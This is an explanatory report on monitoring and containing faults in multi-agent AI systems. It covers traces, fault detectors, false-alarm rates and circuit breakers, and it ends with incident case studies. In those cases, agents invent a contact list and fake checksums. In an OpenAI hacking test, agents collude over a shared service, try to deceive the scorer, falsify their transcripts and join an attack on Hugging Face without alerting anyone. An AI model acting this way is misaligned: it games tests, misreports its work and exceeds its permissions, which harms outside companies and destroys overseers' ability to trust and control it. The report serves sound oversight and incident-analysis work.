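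A replay is good evidence only if it restores everything that mattered in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and including it removed every difference. The final score was the same in all cases, so checking only the score would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing a restored run with the original before using it to explain a failure.

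When the agents in a system have several owners, a full replay is rarely possible. The insurer can replay its own agents up to the suspected step by feeding them the repairer's recorded messages. Once that step is changed, the insurer's agents may ask something new, which the repairer's agent has to answer live. The repairer's agent may be running a different model by then, or it may mistake the question for a real order. Even public services can respond differently the second time. In one of the replays by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

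## Monitoring systems in operation

Replaying a failed run takes time, and the insurer would rather find the misread date before it sends the rejection letter, or at least before the same mistake affects the next hundred claims. To do that, it needs a record that links every agent's work while the system runs, and a way to notice when something in the record is wrong.

### One claim in a distributed trace

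A distributed trace joins the records of several machines. It consists of spans, each of which records one piece of work, such as a model call, with its start and end times, its status and the span that triggered it. For the accident on 3 July, the trace might grow like this:

1. The customer's form arrives. The insurer's harness creates an identifier for the trace and attaches it to every later message about the claim.
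2. The claims agent calls a tool to read the form and stores 7 March as the accident date. Beside the date, the harness stores its source, which is the original text "03-07-2026", its place on the form and the span in which the agent read it.
3. The claims agent hands the case to the assessment agent. The message carries the trace identifier and the identifier of the span that sent it, which links the two agents' work.
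4. The assessment agent asks the repairer's agent for a quote. The repairer's system may file its own spans under the same identifier, but the insurer sees only the request, the reply and the time between them.
5. The assessment agent looks up the policy, which began in May, and finds no cover. Its span lists the two facts it used, the accident date and the start of the policy.
6. The claims agent sends the rejection.

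When the customer complains, an employee can follow the links back from the rejection to the finding that the customer had no cover, then to the date and the ambiguous text on the form. The insurer can also follow the links forwards to find every other decision that used the same date. Without the stored source, the employee would find only a date that looked valid.

*AgentOps Failure Observability* (2026), a proposal for an internet standard, names these steps. The misreading is the root cause. The finding of no cover is a propagation event, because it carries the error forward without adding a new one. The rejection is the terminal event, and the complaint is an exposure event, because it reveals the error. Good monitoring would reveal the error before the rejection.

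The harness should write these records itself, because an agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence. In one 2026 incident, agents falsified records.

### Handoffs with required fields

In free text, the claims agent might hand over the case with the message "Accident on 7 March, driver's door damaged, two photographs attached". The assessment agent has no reason to question it. A structured handoff with required fields would look different:

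| Required field | Value |
|---|---|
| Accident date | 7 March 2026 |
| Date as written on the form | 03-07-2026 |
| Source that confirms the date order | (empty) |
| Damaged part | Driver's door |
| Photographs inspected | 2 of 2 |

The harness can block this handoff until the third field has a value, and the claims agent can then ask the customer for it. The free-text message has the same gap, but a simple program cannot find it there. Such gaps matter because, in fault-injection experiments by Zhou and colleagues, failures were most often silent when part of a message was missing.

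Reid and colleagues list free-text handoffs as a risk factor because neither agent can reliably tell what information the other has or needs. A handoff form with required fields closes only the gaps its designer foresaw, and a model may fill an empty field with a guess. The form should therefore accept "unknown", and those cases should go to a person. The software running the agents should also copy the original text instead of letting the model retype it.

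### What a trace needs to contain

A trace can show that something went wrong without showing where it began. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 artificial traces of a workflow that updates one record, and planted a fault in 216 of them. In a faulty run, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step follows the reference and changes that record, and a final check detects the change.

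Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, detected nearly every fault. With the full trace, they identified the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of faulty runs, depending on the model. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to basic fields that match OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording traces. The models still detected almost every fault, but they found the origin in at most 0.5% of cases. About 99% of their answers named the later step where the damage appeared.

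The content of each decision, here the reference a component selected, mattered most, and without it no model found the origin of any fault. The design partly explains this result, because removing that content made the two faulty runs in each matched pair identical, so no method could have been right more than half the time. Removing provenance, the record of where information came from and what it refers to, lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. The OpenTelemetry fields were a conservative minimum, and a company can add the missing ones.

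Real failures were harder for the same models to diagnose. On traces from three public agent systems, they found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of runs when the content was included, and in none when it was left out.

A detector should also decline to answer when the evidence fits more than one origin. Zhu and Pu gave the models pairs of detailed traces that looked identical but had different origins, and told them to abstain in such cases. Claude Opus 5 still named an origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. All five models abstained when the traces contained very little, so detailed traces that lack the decisive link are more dangerous than sparse ones. When the models were asked to rule out other origins before answering, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 38.9%, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's did not change. An insurer that relied on such an answer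 could easily blame the wrong company.

### How well detectors name and locate faults

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested fault detectors on five multi-agent applications, including a recruitment assistant and a program that writes books. They injected ten types of fault, such as slow tools, corrupted replies and tasks sent to the wrong agent, and recorded traces of 250 faulty runs and 25 clean ones. They then gave the traces to five models to identify the type of fault and the component where it arose.

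DeepSeek-v4-pro did best, identifying the right fault type in 24.8% of faulty runs, the right component in 31% and both in 22%. The other four models, all much smaller, identified the right type in 14% to 19% of runs, compared with 9% for random guessing.

These averages hide large differences between faults. DeepSeek had the right answer among its first three guesses in 24 of 25 runs with a broken tool, but in only one of 25 runs where a guardrail, a check that should block forbidden requests, had let a forbidden request through. The trace of a bypassed guardrail contains an ordinary "pass", so detecting the fault requires knowing what the policy forbids. Giving the models a clean run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults, such as oversized replies, but not with bypassed guardrails.

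Better results are probably possible, since the models had no examples to learn from and the strongest models of late 2026 were not tested. Detecting some of the faults doesn't require a language model. DeepSeek rarely recognised an endless loop, but the benchmark defines one as at least three identical tool calls, which a few lines of code can count.

Balusu's *AgentTelemetry* (2025), an open-source tool built on OpenTelemetry, looks for such patterns. According to its project page, it detected all eight types of fault in its tests, including endless retries, runaway costs and unusual delays. Most of these produce signs that software can count or time. The perfect detection rate also doesn't show how often the tool raises false alarms. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later AgentTelemetry benchmark with 14 fault types, which compares ways of recording a run rather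 than detectors.

CatchBench tests how early a detector can predict failure. It scores detectors by how often they rank a failed run above a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On software tasks, a detector that used the links between steps scored 0.74 after the first quarter of a run. A detector that used only the size of the run so far scored 0.79, because failed runs tended to be shorter. A live monitor could not reproduce this result, since nobody knows when a run is a quarter finished until it ends. On customer-service tasks, no detector reached 0.70 even with the complete trace.

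Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 the finished traces of the 126 Who&When runs by generated teams. In 45% to 50% of runs, the models picked the step that people had labelled as decisive, a better result than earlier models achieved.

A detector can also work without reading messages. Ottun (2025), in *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight*, a thesis at the University of Tartu, describes AntiVenom, a method that looks for bad training data by monitoring a device's processor. Ten small computers jointly trained a model to recognise objects, some of them using blurred, obscured or mislabelled pictures. The bad data caused larger corrections to the model, which changed the pattern of processor load. Simple classifiers used that pattern to distinguish bad data from clean with an average accuracy of 76% to 80%. If the errors fell evenly on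 both groups, the method would wrongly flag 20% to 24% of clean devices.

AntiVenom could suit companies that train a model together, because none of them has to reveal its data. It is less promising for agents, since an agent that misreads a photograph probably uses about as much computing as one that reads it correctly.

### Why most alarms are false

Most of the judges that looked for rare software bugs raised mainly false alarms, and false alarms are also a problem for monitors of live runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and flags runs that differ. The monitor caught 54% of failures but also flagged 17% of healthy runs.

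Suppose the insurer's system gets 1% of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong. The monitor would catch 54 of the 100 wrong claims and flag 1,683 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 145 hours a month finding 54 errors. In general, if a share p of runs fail and the monitor flags a share d of failures and f of healthy runs, the share of alarms that are real is

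d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)].

If half of all runs failed, as in many experiments, 76% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. At a failure rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to about 0.5% for half of the alarms to be real. The benchmark of 275 traces is too small to show whether a detector achieves this. DeepSeek wrongly reported a fault in three of the 25 clean runs, which is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate from about 3% to 31%.

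Checking every alarm a second time reduces the workload but misses more failures. In Dubey's tests, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge detected 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. If its errors were independent of the monitor's, passing the insurer's 1,737 alarms to the judge would leave about 30 real alarms and 88 false ones. A quarter of those left would be real, but the insurer would miss 70 of the 100 wrong claims.

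Fixed checks did better than either. Ordinary code that recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the agent's tool results caught 60% of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised this to 96%. The checks raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, or in 64 more that Dubey collected later. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be 2.3%, or about 230 false alarms a month for the insurer. Fixed checks also work only for answers that software can recalculate, such as the sum on an invoice.

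How well a learned monitor works also depends on the model it is applied to. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and did no better than chance at separating them from failures. Recalibration fixed this.

### Who can see what

The monitoring available to the insurer depends on the level of governance:

| Governance | Records the insurer can read | What it cannot establish alone |
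|---|---|---|
| Singular | Messages, tool calls and stored facts of every agent | What happened inside a model provider's service |
| Federated | Its own records and whatever the agreement obliges partners to share | Whether a partner's records are complete and true |
| Open | Its own records and the messages it receives | Who the other agent belongs to and how it reached its answer |

Even under singular governance, people with access to everything may not understand it. Reid and colleagues point out that the reasons for a decision may be spread over several agents' contexts, and that agents can act faster than people can review them. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a typical full trace was about 108,000 tokens long. DeepSeek was about as accurate with a summary of one line per span, which cost a ninth as much to analyse.

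When dealing with another company's agent, the insurer first has to know which agent it is. Kube Agentic Networking is a project for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run their services. It proposes that messages carry the trace identifier and identifiers for the agent and the user who delegated authority to it. The receiving service can then check permissions and limit the rate of requests. But the sender supplies these identifiers, so another company also needs a digital signature to verify them. Because agents may exist only briefly and punishment does not deter them, a useful identity has to be traceable to the organisation responsible for the agent.

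Organisations also have to pass provenance information to each other. If the repairer's quote identifies the photograph it was based on and the version of the agent that read the photograph, the insurer can check whether the photograph shows the right car and find all other quotes from that version.

Privacy and commercial secrecy limit how much companies will share. A prompt may contain customer information or the lowest price a repairer will accept. AgentTelemetry offers three settings. The first records only the structure of a run, the second adds details such as model names and costs, and the third includes the full prompts and replies. The second is the default and protects customers by leaving out much of the content that Zhu and Pu found necessary for locating a fault.

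One compromise is for each company to keep its full records and share only the structure, along with a signed cryptographic hash of each record. In a dispute, the repairer could show the relevant record to a neutral investigator, who would check it against the hash. A match would prove that the repairer had not changed the record since sharing the hash, but not that the record was true.

Common standards would make such exchanges easier, but they are at an early stage. OpenTelemetry has standard names for agent runs, model calls and tool calls, but these were still experimental in mid-2026 and could change, according to *Agent observability*, a guide from the industry foundation AAIF. The proposals for failure records and for agent identifiers are drafts. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which includes agent identity.

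### Shared reports and a measure of system-level risk

Some faults are too rare for any one company to recognise. Suppose the repairer's agent misreads one photograph in 500, and 20 insurers each send it 100 claims a month. Each insurer would see an average of one error every five months and might dismiss it as a fluke, but together they would see four a month. A shared report could include the type of fault, the agent's version, the time and the step, without the customer's name or the price. If the reports included prices, competing insurers could use them to align what they pay.

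Reports like these could feed into a measure of risk for the whole system. One simple version adds up the expected loss from every possible cause:

R = Σ p·V·(1 − c).

For each cause, p is the chance that it produces a fault in a given month, V is the value of the payments that depend on it, and c is the share of bad payments that checks would stop. V comes from a dependency map, which records whose output each agent relies on. Warning signs, such as a sudden jump in average quotes, would raise p.

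Suppose a repairer's agent has a 5% chance of a fault that would affect $200,000 of payments, and checks would stop half of the bad payments. This risk adds $5,000 to the expected loss. If one company supplies the model behind the repairer's agent, the assessment agent and the agent that checks them, a bad update could affect all three. The chance of such an update is only 1%, but it would affect $3 million of payments, and the checks would stop only 10% of the bad ones because the checking agent shares the fault. This adds $27,000 to the expected loss. An inventory that treated the three agents as independent would omit this larger risk.

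These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Companies rarely know which models their partners' suppliers use, and the weak results on early prediction suggest that warning signs would often be misleading. None of the detector experiments above involved companies with separate records and interests. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, all the agents ran on one model that the researchers controlled. Reid and colleagues also say that methods for evaluating multi-agent systems and standards for agent identity still need work.

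### Stopping a fault that is spreading

A circuit breaker is software that cuts a connection after too many failures. If three of the last ten quotes from the repairer's agent failed a check, the insurer's harness might stop sending it work for an hour, then send one test request. If that succeeds, normal traffic resumes.

Automatic stopping makes false alarms more harmful. If the check wrongly rejects 2% of good quotes, independently of one another, a healthy repairer has a 0.09% chance of three or more rejections in ten quotes. At 17%, the chance is 23%, and the breaker would repeatedly cut off healthy repairers.

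Quarantine isolates a suspect agent together with the work that depends on it. If the insurer learns that the repairer's agent has misread photographs since Tuesday, it can use provenance records to find the claims that relied on the agent's quotes from that period and hold only their payments. Without these records, it has to hold every payment since Tuesday or let the bad ones through.

The insurer can then repair some of the affected runs. When Dubey's monitoring system flagged a run, it went back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and ran the rest again, although, like any rollback, this cannot undo a payment. It rescued 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again, and the overall success rate rose from 52% to 73%.

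OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the fault spreads. If a false claim reaches new agents every five seconds and each newly misled agent misleads 1.5 others on average, about 49 agents will have accepted it after 35 seconds. Each further 35 seconds before the halt order would multiply the number of newly misled agents by 17, as long as enough agents remained. The delay in noticing the fault is therefore likely to matter more than the speed of the halt.

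A halt also leaves work half done, including payments whose outcome is unknown. OpenAI can order a halt because it controls the machines. The insurer can stop its own agents and refuse the repairer's messages, but the repairer's agent may keep sending the same bad quotes to other insurers.

### One central monitor or several local ones

A central monitor could connect events that look harmless on their own, such as small errors at 20 insurers. If it could also block messages, like the filter that Xie and colleagues tested, it might keep a false claim from reaching most agents.

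A shared monitor would also create a new single point of failure. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. During that time, the agents either stop, which delays every claim, or continue without supervision. A mistaken or malicious halt order could shut down every company at once, and a break-in could expose all their records. Monitoring also makes a system more complicated. *The SPATIAL Architecture* (Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard built to show operators how trustworthy an application's AI components are, and reports that the added sensors made the application harder to develop and maintain.

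Within one company, a central halt is usually worth these risks, because the company already has authority over every agent and can keep a backup. Between companies, it is safer for each company to enforce its own hard limits, such as a maximum payment, and to share only trace identifiers and fault reports, because the local limits keep working when the shared service is down.

If a network does need a common halt, it can split the authority to order one among several monitors. For example, it could require two of three independent monitors to agree, so that one faulty monitor can neither cause a halt nor prevent one. The monitors would need different owners and preferably different models, or they might all miss the same fault. Federated companies could write the two-of-three rule into their agreement. In an open environment nobody can impose it, so the insurer would still depend on its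 own limits and its ability to stop dealing with an agent.

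## Incidents in which faults spread between agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from faults that researchers introduced on purpose, but incident reports describe unplanned ones. The records of two cases follow an error from agent to agent in unusual detail. In 2025, four agents spent days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company.

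### The list that never existed

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several developers pursue goals together for two hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and writes its own memory, and the agents share a group chat that people can join. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts how four agents tried to write a story called "Resonance" and celebrate it with 100 people. The agents were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

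The false list gained credibility in several steps:

1. For no apparent reason, o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people. The exact number made it sound as if somebody had counted them.
2. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The list now had a file name that other agents could refer to.
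3. The agents wrote the list into their memories, so it was an established fact when they next started work.
4. All four searched for the missing contents. o3 even reported checksums, which are numbers that software calculates from a file's contents, for files that did not exist.
5. Several people told the agents that the list had never existed, but the search went on.
6. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 later added some media outlets. The invention had now produced real lists with real addresses.

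The agents gave up after four days. The details about memories and checksums are less certain than the rest because they come from AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model summarised. The timeline also quotes an organiser's message about a related false belief, that the agents had lost responses to their sign-up form. The organiser suspected that one agent had made this up "and then you all recorded it to your memory".

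Once the list was in four agents' memories, it seemed to have four independent sources, but the information in all four came from o3. A majority vote would have confirmed that the list existed. Using models from three developers gave no protection, because variety helps only if each agent checks a claim for itself. The mistake would have been much easier to find if each memory had included a note that the only source was a chat message from o3.

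The corrections may have failed because the agents received each one only once but kept returning to their memories. Repetition is not the whole explanation, though. Gemini emailed all the other agents a real picture for the story, and they ignored it. The organisers were still trying to find out why only some information sticks. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* tentatively attributes o3's inventions to its tendency to fill gaps with made-up placeholders and to assume that it was in charge. The organisers had not caught it expressing an intention to lie.

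### OpenAI's agents find a common channel

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened instead. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

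All the agents used the same internal service to install software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed other agents using the service and left a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

Much of this activity was based on the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how the agents had obtained the hidden codes. The agents had concluded this from a public description of the test, but OpenAI's version made no such check. They had worked out the codes within hours without breaking into anything, and could have submitted them for full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer.

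The group did correct some of its errors. When one agent predicted a wave of system restarts and the prediction failed, others quickly rejected the theory. The belief about the scorer was harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and so could not report its score.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from the company's systems and shared it. The proportion of active agents taking part soon rose from about 20% to over 90%, when 533 agents were using the message board. About 700 agents took part in total.

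### Shared conditions and the influence of peers

The agents had several things in common that made them likely to act alike. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join.

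The agents were also very similar, with about 95% of those involved running the same internal research model and the rest running GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were already using the shared service to exchange messages, and found that training had reinforced this behaviour. After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the service, which erased the old messages but did not remove the models' tendency to write them. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had created a new board.

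Agents also influenced one another directly. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation, although no agent had the authority to give it.

Some agents refused to take part, and agents occasionally restrained each other. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent. But no agent alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

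The figure of over 90% does not show how likely agents in general are to follow their peers into an attack. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, and Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. A model also classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as wanting to help peers, though Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely. The incident also had no comparison group that faced the same tasks without the messages.

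### Records that agents had altered

Agents had falsified the record in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7%. The alterations were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. There was little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

Investigators still depend on these records. If an agent can change its own trace, the trace is closer to the agent's account of events than to an independent record. Careful alterations are harder to find than crude ones, so 7% is a minimum, and a transcript that looks normal is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, so the two reports may refer to different logs.

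A separate record made the problem more manageable. Wijk and colleagues looked for the agents that had written 100 random messages from the board, and estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. They also found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but saw no attempt succeed.

The agents had trouble telling who had written what. After some cases of impersonation, at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys, and together they signed 429 messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

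### Two companies with half the evidence each

OpenAI had several early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the shared service, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped. The leaders who responded to the outage a week later did not realise how significant the messages were.

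Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its internal systems but did not at first connect it to the break-in. The companies found the connection on 20 July, when they compared evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and both companies had come across the same outside account in their investigations.

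It took nine days from the start of the main attack to identify its source, even though all the attacking agents belonged to one company. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI had the transcripts but had not looked for an attack in them. An insurer and a repairer would have the same difficulty if each held half of the trace without knowing that the other's half was relevant.

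### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their investigation therefore did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. For those matters, the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

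OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

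Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying in its analysis but could not rule this out. A model from another developer would have been a more independent reader, though it might have made some of the same errors. The investigators could not run the internal research model, so they could not repeat the events with one condition changed.

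### Poor isolation or a shared tendency

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare "confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. On this reading, better engineering can prevent a repeat. Anderson writes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring for these evaluations. OpenAI itself says that its software for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on them, and that it had left out other protections it gives customers.

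OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In its later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell when they ran with the public product's instructions and harness, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. These results suggest that the missing protections mattered a great deal. But OpenAI made the estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for, and the people who received the alert of 27 June let the run continue.

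The AI Village provides some support for the view that the set-up was decisive. In a comparison with their own experiment, its organisers report that the agents did not resort to desperate measures when given tasks the organisers considered impossible, such as reducing global poverty as much as they could. Those agents always had safeguards and an address to write to for help, and they received no reward for succeeding. The organisers admit that they chose their comparisons with hindsight.

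Anderson warns of "sudden turns", in which many copies of a model begin to misbehave together because they face the same situation. The rapid spread of the attack fits this description, but agents may have persuaded one another, as with the "GO" message, or similar agents may have independently reacted alike. Agents had created two message boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first, which suggests a common tendency. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could give copies of a model the same impossible task and vary only whether they see messages from peers who are already cheating.

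Similar behaviour occurred in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It found no resulting harm, partly because a human reviewer refused to accept malicious code. Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the misbehaviour.

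The two readings are compatible. Isolation and monitoring limit what a group of agents can do, and a shared tendency determines how many join in once one agent finds a gap in those controls. In decentralised systems, the shared tendency is the greater worry, because the agents cannot be isolated from each other. An insurer's agent has to exchange messages with the repairer's agent to do its job, and no single company can monitor both.

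### Outages without a misbehaving agent

AI systems can also fail together even when every agent works as intended. OpenAI reports that, on 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at one of its infrastructure providers disrupted traffic to and from one region. The disruption affected ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic then caused a second disruption. Service fully recovered almost seven hours after the first disruption began. If an insurer's assessment agent, the agent that checks it and the repairer's agent all used that interface, all three could have stopped at once.

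Choosing models from different developers does not always prevent this. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of the world's websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), a database change doubled the size of a file. The network copied the file to all its machines, where it exceeded a limit in the software and made the software fail. Having many machines gave no protection because they all received the same file. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about five and a half hours. Because the outage affected both services, an insurer that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost both.

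Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a common cause from a coincidence. When several AI services failed at around the same time in September 2026, OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, these explanations did not settle whether the failures had a common cause.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

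Case reports show that a kind of failure is possible and sometimes how it unfolded, but not how often it happens. Nobody has published how many tests companies have run that are comparable to OpenAI's, so one such attack could be a rate of one in ten or one in a thousand.

The large counts within an incident do not help, because the agents were not independent. The 700 attackers were part of a single event. The British institute reports how many runs it made, but its figure of ten in 122 applies to an exercise with unusual permissions. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are little evidence of how likely another agent is to start one.

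The available cases are also limited to those that became public. The AI Village runs in public, Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, and unusual network traffic alerted the British institute. A false contact list inside a company might never attract attention. All three cases of misbehaviour come from experiments or tests in which one organisation ran the agents. None involved an error that spread between the working agents of several companies. Such errors could be rare, few companies may yet connect their agents in this way, or nobody may have traced one. To estimate how common such errors are, researchers would need companies to publish how many multi-agent runs they monitored, including those in which nothing went wrong.
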